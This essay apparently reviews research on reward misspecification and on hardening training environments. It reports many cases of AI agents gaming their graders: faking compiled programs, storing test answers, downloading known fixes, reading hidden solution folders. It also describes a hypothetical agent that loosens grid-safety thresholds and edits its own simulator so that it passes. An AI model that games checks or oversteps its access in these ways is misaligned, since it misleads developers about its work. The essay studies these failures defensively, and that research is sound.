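Comparing two reward functions directly, without training an agent, can make the analysis of rewards less dependent on a single environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of why this is useful. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward is highest for A, then C, then B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and the learned reward looks correct. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

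Their measure, EPIC, deliberately leaves out the transition rules. It first converts each reward function to a standard form to remove potential shaping, which never changes the best policy. It then calculates how strongly the two standard forms correlate over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts the correlation to a distance from 0 to 1. Because the calculation doesn't use the transition rules, it can include transitions that are impossible in training but may become possible later.

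Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by maximising the wrong function, in any environment with the same states and actions. The limit is

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (distance) / (1 − γ),

where K compares how often the best policies make each transition with how often the coverage distribution includes it. For a grid of 25 cells with four actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 25² × 4 = 2,500. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of +1 or −1, the limit is then 400,000 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 20 in this setting, so in the worst case the guarantee is informative only for distances below 0.00005. Gleave and colleagues did find that EPIC predicted how well trained agents would do in their experiments.

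The choice of coverage distribution also depends on the designer's picture of the environment. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, and note that excluding impossible ones tightens the guarantee. A designer who believes the partition is solid would exclude transitions that cross it. No value of K then satisfies the theorem's condition for a robot that does cross, so the guarantee doesn't apply to that robot.

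Including all transitions causes a different problem. Suppose two reward functions give the same large, varied rewards, in the thousands, to transitions that never happen. On the transitions that do happen, one gives +1 where the other gives −1. They correlate almost perfectly, so EPIC puts them close together, yet they reward opposite behaviour. *STARC* (2023) uses pairs like this to prove that no measure built like EPIC is sound. The earlier guarantee still holds, but it scales with the size of the rewards and so allows large losses here. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), EPIC is also feasible only in small environments, because computing its standard form requires access to all transitions.

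*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes DARD, a measure that compares reward functions relative to a transition model. The paper recommends DARD for settings where the transition model is unlikely to change much, including many physical ones. In one experiment, errors in a learned transition model made reward functions look more alike than they were. In the warehouse, a comparison that used the designer's transition rules would find no difference between her written reward and her true one, since nothing crosses a solid partition.

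A distance measure that uses the dynamics is more relevant to a particular environment than one that ignores them, but it covers fewer environments and inherits any mistakes in its model of the dynamics. To check whether her reward depends on a particular rule, someone could run the comparison with and without that rule and see whether the distance changes, but she would have to suspect the rule first.

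### When the reward is all a designer controls

The strongest argument for studying the reward anyway is that it is often the only thing designers can change. Someone who deploys a delivery robot in a city can't redesign the pavements or decide how pedestrians behave. A penalty can also cover more routes than a repair to the environment. If the reward function can detect a crossing, one penalty discourages the robot from crossing through a curtain, a gap or a bug in the simulator, whereas a board bolted to the curtain blocks only that route.

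In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse this situation in general terms. The designer writes a reward for outcomes, and a highly capable agent then learns how the environment works and maximises that reward. They treat the environment as random, whereas the definitions above fix one. They also assume that the written reward contains no information about the environment beyond what follows from the designer's preferences, so in effect she writes the reward before anyone knows what will be possible.

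They prove a lower bound, in bits, on how much information about her preferences the written reward must contain to be safe. The bound is a product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is 1 divided by the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent can bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. The second factor is there because the environment may make any one safe outcome impossible. The agent then needs another, so the reward has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly. A designer who can't tell in advance which outcomes will be available faces the same difficulty as with outcomes A, B and C.

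Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount of information is prohibitive, but this depends on the numbers. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, maximising an unrelated reward scores around 0.001, and each outcome is attainable with probability one in a million. The formula then gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easily manageable. But they are considering much rarer safe outcomes. For an agent that writes and runs a company's software, they estimate that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that millions or billions of outcomes might have to be listed. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which isn't true of human preferences. A second version of the theorem groups similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little if similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the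 same environments.

They agree that a designer can usually patch a reward once she has identified a particular failure, and that "no single bad outcome is inevitable". But there are too many possible failures to list in advance. This supports the argument about penalties, because although a penalty would have prevented each failure, the designer can't write them all beforehand.

Marklund and colleagues suggest two remedies, limiting how capable the agent is and updating the reward as the agent acts. They don't suggest changing the environment, which follows from how they set up the problem. A designer who builds a simulator, or decides which files an agent can edit, knows something about the environment and can make some outcomes unattainable. In the paper's hypothetical example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing tests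 in a simulator. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Marklund and colleagues present this as a failure of the reward. But the agent also had permission to edit both the thresholds and the simulator, and the utility company could have withheld that permission without knowing how to write a better reward.

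## How can designers find out what an environment permits, and does correcting it work?

The warehouse designer never steered the robot into the partition, because she hadn't noticed she was assuming anything about it. The easiest way to find such mistakes is to write down the assumptions before training and test each one against the code.

### Testing assumptions before training

For the warehouse, a short list might look like this:

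| Assumption | Test | Can the robot make it false? |
|---|---|---|
| The partition is solid | Drive the robot at every part of it, from both sides | Only by damaging it |
| The robot can only drive | List the action set and try every action | No |
| A run ends only on delivery or after 20 steps | Put the robot on every square and see where the run ends | No |
| The aisle round the partition stays open | Look for a clear route at the start and end of each run | Yes, by leaving a pallet there |

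The first three tests would have exposed the soft partition, the "throw" action and the ditch. In a small environment, the designer can also calculate the best policy exactly, as Farsang and Szegletes did for the recycling robot, and watch what that policy does. In a larger one, she can score deliberately useless policies. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking that a policy scores about zero if it does nothing, always fails or always gives the same answer.

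Their paper describes a language model that the company General Reasoning trained in 147 environments, and one example shows why safeguards need testing too. Agents had to write a database server from scratch in the programming language Rust. One agent submitted a Rust program that only started a server written in Python. The engineers had set up a sandbox to prevent this, but it always failed to start, and the grading program ran submissions without it. The engineers would have found the problem before training if they had submitted such a program as a test.

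But designers can't test an assumption they haven't noticed. General Reasoning also audited its environments before training, but found many types of flaw only by looking at what the agents did.

### Assumptions that a controller can break

The last column of the table reflects a long-studied problem in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a logical specification. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) explain in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* that the specification describes assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the controller must achieve. It is "realizable" if some controller can achieve the guarantees when the assumptions hold. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) traces this division into assumptions and guarantees to work by Misra and Chandy in 1981.

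The whole specification is then a single implication:

assumptions → guarantees.

In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. Suppose the warehouse specification is "if the aisle stays open, the robot delivers every parcel within 20 steps". A robot that blocks the aisle with a pallet satisfies this specification without delivering anything.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) discusses several repairs. Under one of them, the controller loses if it breaks a safety guarantee before the environment has broken a safety assumption. (A safety condition requires that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite moment.) This rules out a robot that misses its deadline at step 20 and blocks the aisle at step 30, but it still permits a robot that blocks the aisle at step 5 and then misses the deadline. The repair also doesn't help if the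 guarantee is only that the parcel will arrive eventually, because there is no moment at which the robot has definitely broken that guarantee. A stricter repair requires the controller to be "assumption preserving", which means it must never prevent the environment from meeting the assumptions. A robot that leaves pallets in the aisle would fail this requirement.

Designers can also choose their assumptions more carefully. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) studies "ensurable" assumptions, which no controller strategy can make false. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) suggests computing the positions from which the system could falsify a safety assumption, so that designers can compare them with what they expected. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) gives the guarantees priority over the assumptions. Its controllers still try to meet the guarantees after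 an assumption fails, with the environment's help if necessary.

An assumption can also be too strong. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives an example in which a system must eventually grant every request, but a cancel signal forces it to withhold the grant. If the environment always sends the cancel signal, the system can never grant anything. Assuming that nobody ever cancels makes the specification realizable but rules out cancelling, which is an ordinary use of the system. The paper's preferred assumption is the weaker one that the environment eventually stops cancelling while a request is waiting.

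Unlike a synthesised controller, a reinforcement learning agent gains from breaking an assumption only if doing so raises its reward. This can easily happen. In hide-and-seek, for example, the hiders learned to move the frozen seekers, which were supposed to stay put. So for each assumption on her list, a designer should ask whether it is true at the start and whether the agent could increase its reward by making it false.

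### Auditing behaviour during training

Rising rewards during training can hide a problem, as they did in the StarCraft II battles. General Reasoning therefore audited the behavior of its agents, which worked in teams of up to nine. Every one to three days, the engineers examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions.

They looked for events that should be impossible, such as two final results in one session, and for sessions lost to crashes. They searched the logs for suspicious actions, such as reading the grading program's files. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the submitted work and checked what it did. Another warning sign was a large group of sessions with exactly the same score. In one environment, where agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly programs, 53 of 225 sessions scored exactly 28.74. A program that printed "error" for every input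 got that score, which was 75% of the best legitimate score.

Over the whole run, the company made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Zarov and colleagues group the flaws by mechanism, but most of them can also be matched to a part of the task specification:

| Flaw | Example | Part of the specification | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Feedback on a failed attempt lists the hidden tests | Transition rules | 60 |
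| Recoverable solutions | A software project's history still contains the fix | Action set | 14 |
| Delegation | A program meant to be new runs an existing one | Action set | 15 |
| Ungraded endings | An input that nobody graded ends the episode | Termination condition | 24 |
| Repeated submissions | The environment grades a second submission after the first | Termination condition | 48 |
| Constant answers | "Always fail" earns much of the score | Reward function | 16 |
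| Reward design | The reward grows with the number of tool calls | Reward function | 11 |
| Lookup tables | A program stores the answers to public tests | Reward function | 2 |

The categories overlap, so the numbers can't be added up. The 48 repositories all adopted a general software update, and the flaw may have done no harm in some of them. Many repositories also had ordinary faults, such as crashes (49 repositories) and wrong grades or broken tasks (34). These faults also affect what the model learns. If a grading failure produces a score of zero, training treats it as a real outcome and discourages whatever the agent was doing.

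Which part a fault belongs to is sometimes debatable, as with Osei's rug. A leaked answer could count as a fault in the reward, because the reward doesn't distinguish copying from solving. But the engineers responded to leaks by returning only the score and some counts, which changed what happens after a submission without changing how the score was calculated.

General Reasoning reported these figures about its own work, and they count fixes, not how often agents exploited each flaw. The company also didn't train a second model without the fixes. The audit is therefore good evidence that such flaws are common, but we can't tell from it how much the fixes improved the trained model.

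### When one repair leads to the next exploit

Many coding environments contain a real software project as it was just before someone fixed a bug, and the agent's task is to fix that bug again. In the open environment OpenSWE, the project's later history, including the real fix, was still available. General Reasoning removed that history, but a later audit found that in 24 of 66 sessions the agent had downloaded the project or the fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

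In a similar case, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The test programs were public, so an agent could store their correct outputs in a table and look them up. To prevent this, the environment already renamed variables and changed the spacing in the test programs, but one agent built a table that ignored names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best legitimate compiler. After the engineers also began changing the structure of the programs, the table failed to match 98.6% of the programs. Zarov and colleagues say that the complete fix is to generate new test programs every time.

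To see why this happens, suppose one warehouse has all three of the earlier flaws. The robot throws the parcel, because that returns 9. If the designer removes the throw action, the robot drives through the partition for a return of 8. If she then makes the partition solid, it drives into the ditch for −1, which still beats the −2 for the intended route. This is arguably worse than the original behavior, since the robot no longer delivers anything. The robot behaves as she wanted only after she fixes the ditch too.

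So a designer who closes routes one at a time should expect the agent to use the next-best one. Zarov and colleagues draw the same lesson and recommend enforcing the property that matters instead of blocking each symptom. To enforce "written from scratch in Rust", for example, they check the source code and how the program was built, because watching the program run had missed too many violations.

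An agent may also keep looking for a route after designers have removed it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) had eight models attempt 20 difficult tasks three times each. The tasks came from three large software projects, the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM. The agents could read the code and plan a fix, but could not change anything. Gui had removed the projects' later version history and cut off the network, so there was no existing solution to find.

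Nearly every model tried to recover the answer anyway. Agents typically began honestly and, when they got stuck, searched the project's history for a later fix. Some then inspected the version-control system's internal storage or searched the rest of the disk. Models made at least one such attempt on 18 of the 20 tasks, and the other two were among the easier ones by Gui's measure. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline. Its only flagged action was looking up installed packages in a task about a faulty build system, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

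This study measures how often agents look for leaks, not how many environments have them. Its criteria are also so broad that listing the folders where a system keeps its libraries counts as an attempt in the most serious category, although a programmer might do that for innocent reasons. Gui argues that models learned to look for leaks by training in environments that leaked solutions. That is plausible, since the General Reasoning audit found the finished code in 519 of the 2,698 tasks of one open coding environment. But testing this would require training models with and without leaks, and Gui only examined models that were already trained.

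If the explanation is right, fixing an environment late has limited benefits. The exploit will no longer work there, but the model may already have the habit and try the exploit in the next environment, which may still permit it.

### Measuring with planted loopholes

Audits depend on somebody recognising an exploit in the logs. People are slow at this, and language models used instead make mistakes. Designers can instead plant a known loophole and automatically record whether the agent uses it. Roth and colleagues call the result a hack-verifiable environment.

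They place a layer of software between the agent and an existing environment, so that every action passes through it. The designer describes each planted loophole as a function

h(observation, action),

which equals 1 if the action uses the loophole and 0 otherwise. Detecting an exploit then takes no judgement, only a calculation. The earlier section on actions described one loophole in their text games, a file containing the answer. There were three others:

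| Planted loophole | Average rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| File containing the answer | 12.7% | 0% and 56.3% |
| Bug in the game's rules | 34.8% | 8% and 50% |
| File containing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% and 60% |
| File that changes what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0% and 31.4% |

Each rate is the share of three-game series in which the model used the loophole at least once, and the four rates average 17.2%. A low rate for one loophole didn't predict a low rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bugs least of the 12 models but tampered with what its opponent read far more than any other. The rate for bugs may be too high, because a weaker model can trigger a bug by accident.

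The models generally exploited more on harder versions of a game. Three of them also played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. They often needed several games to find the answer file, but once they had found it, they almost always used it again. A short test on easy tasks will therefore tend to underestimate how much models exploit.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic programming and computer-administration tasks. They added a folder with the reference solution and the tests, and software that recorded any access to those files. They then varied how much the prompt revealed:

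| Instruction | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 34% | 23% | 45% | 48% |
| Avoid any vulnerability | 17% | 16% | 12% | 25% | 60% |
| Avoid an information leak | 2% | 6% | 2% | 6% | 52% |
| Don't open solutions or tests | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 7% |
| Don't read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 16% |

A designer who doesn't know about a loophole can only give the general warning in the second row. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate went up, but with fewer than 90 runs in each condition, that could be chance. Naming the kind of file lowered the rate much more, but a designer who knows which files to name could also remove them.

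All these rates are lower bounds on exploitation, because the software detects only the planted loopholes and the original tasks may have others. It is less clear whether every flagged run is exploitation. The paper describes a README file in the folder as indicating that agents should stay out, but the printed text only explains what the folder contains. The software also counts a run the same whether the agent copies silently or tells the user. In one run without any instruction, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report to the user that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the work without them.

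The same model can also cheat at very different rates on different tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* compared four of its models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks from Zhong and colleagues, but on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 had the highest cheating rate of the four on the planted files but the lowest on the impossible tasks.

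Planted loopholes show how readily an agent exploits a loophole, but not which unplanned ones an environment has. They could still help estimate how many unplanned loopholes remain by showing what share of loopholes an audit finds. Suppose an audit finds 8 of 10 planted loopholes and 12 unplanned ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the 12 are about 80% of the unplanned loopholes, so roughly 3 more remain. Neither paper tries this, and unplanned loopholes are probably harder to find than planted ones, so the estimate would probably be too low.

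### How much does hardening help?

Hardening means changing an environment to block an unintended route to reward. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured its effect on 13 models from 2024 and 2025. The tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. They can be solved honestly, but they also contain shortcuts like those in ordinary test environments, such as a file of precomputed answers next to the input data.

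Hardening reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman recalculated the correct answers separately instead of relying on what the agents reported, so the success rate is informative. In one run, OpenAI's o3 copied its answer from the precomputed file, but it solved the task properly once the file was removed. At least in this benchmark, then, the models mostly did not need the shortcuts.

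The hardened version combined four changes, which Thaman also tested one at a time. Some of them alter the environment, some the scorer, and some both:

| Change | What it alters | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% |
| Fewer files that the agent can read | Environment | 4.1% |
| Verification of each step | Mainly the scorer | 4.4% |
| Random file names or markers that must carry through | Both | 5.2% |
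| Strict scoring outside the sandbox, and protected files | Both | 3.8% |
| All four | Both | 0.8% |

The clearest change to the environment removed 2.4 percentage points, and the clearest change to the scorer removed 2.1. The ablation gives no confidence intervals, so this small difference shouldn't be used to rank them. The largest single reduction came from a mixed change, and the results don't show how much of it came from protecting the files.

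The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, which is more than the 6.5% there was to remove, so some exploits must have been stoppable in more than one way. If each change independently let through its own share of exploits, the combined rate would be

6.5% × (4.1/6.5) × (4.4/6.5) × (5.2/6.5) × (3.8/6.5) ≈ 1.3%.

The measured 0.8% is a little lower. This supports using several kinds of change together, though it doesn't show that a designer needs all four.

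Harder tasks led to more exploitation here too. When Thaman made honest solutions more laborious without adding shortcuts, the exploitation rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment also used models that had already finished training, so none of them could learn, over thousands of attempts, what the hardened environment still permitted.

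### Patching against a model that keeps learning

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied repairs made during training. They built 72 simulated regulatory settings, 32 of them based on real rules whose loopholes regulators or courts later addressed. A language model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. A second model translates the plan into actions and calculates the outcome. Whenever a plan successfully exploits a loophole, the system writes a patch, adds it to the rules, and then gives zero reward to any later plan that violates it.

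Without being told to look for loopholes, the model produced plans that matched an average of 61% of the later amendments in the settings based on real rules. In a setting about pharmaceutical patents, the first loophole it found had been closed by the US Congress in 2003.

Liu and colleagues then extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of these settings. The model found between 12 and 65 loopholes in each, and new ones appeared throughout. The patches did have an effect, since scores peaked early in most of the settings. But later plans often used the same mechanism, reworded to fit the patches better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that targeted an exploit's visible form rather than its mechanism. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many of the historical loopholes the model found.

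This result need not contradict Thaman's, because the two studies tested different repairs. Thaman removed some files and protected others, so some routes no longer existed. In Liu and colleagues' regulatory simulation, the transition rules never changed. Each patch consisted of a sentence and a zero reward, so the forbidden actions still worked and the repair depended entirely on recognising them. In the warehouse example, this would be like penalising crossings of the partition without making it solid.

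The training set-up also encouraged the search by giving a plan extra reward for beating the best score so far. Language models wrote the patches, and real regulators might write better ones. Language models also ran the simulation and judged the matches, and human annotators agreed with the judge on 93 of 100 pairs.

General Reasoning's audit comes closest to combining the two, since its engineers changed the environments while the model was still learning. Its agents switched from one route to another, so the adaptation that Liu and colleagues saw with patches made of words also occurs with changes to the environment itself. Some fixes appear to have lasted, but the paper describes individual cases and doesn't measure how many held. Nobody seems to have trained the same model in original and hardened versions of an environment and compared its behavior, which would settle whether correcting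 the environment works.

### What closing a route can cost

Some unforeseen solutions are worth keeping, such as the six-legged robot's walk on its elbows and the wheeled robots' spin towards the light. A designer who allowed only the behaviours she expected would have ruled out both.

Hardening can also interfere with ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests made models worse at solvable tasks. General Reasoning had to correct 23 repositories where checks blocked legitimate programs, or where a grader or an output limit hid results. Cutting off the network would have stopped agents from downloading solutions, but it would also have blocked software packages that some tasks require. The company instead wrote rules for individual sites and types of request. These rules needed exceptions because some package sites also host later versions of the project that the agent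 is supposed to fix.

The warehouse numbers give a rough idea of when closing a route is worthwhile. As before, the long way round is worth −2, and driving through the partition is worth 8, or −92 if people work behind it. Let q be the designer's probability that people do work there. Leaving the route open is then worth

8(1 − q) − 92q = 8 − 100q

on average, while closing it is worth −2. She should close it if q is above 10%.

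She could also find out first. If checking costs k points per run, she ends up with the better option in either case, for an average of

8 − 10q − k.

If q is 10%, checking is the best choice as long as it subtracts less than 9 points. If q is 1%, it has to subtract less than 0.9 points; otherwise she should leave the route open. But a designer rarely knows q, or how bad the harm would be, for a route she has only just discovered.

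Designers also have alternatives to closing a route. Some models cheated less when given an explicit way to stop, and inverse reward design makes a robot cautious about features the designer may not have considered. But if the route looks harmless and might be useful, the simplest option is to keep it open and monitor its use. General Reasoning's network filter has a mode that records which requests a new rule would refuse but lets them through, so the engineers can see what honest work the rule would block before they enforce it.
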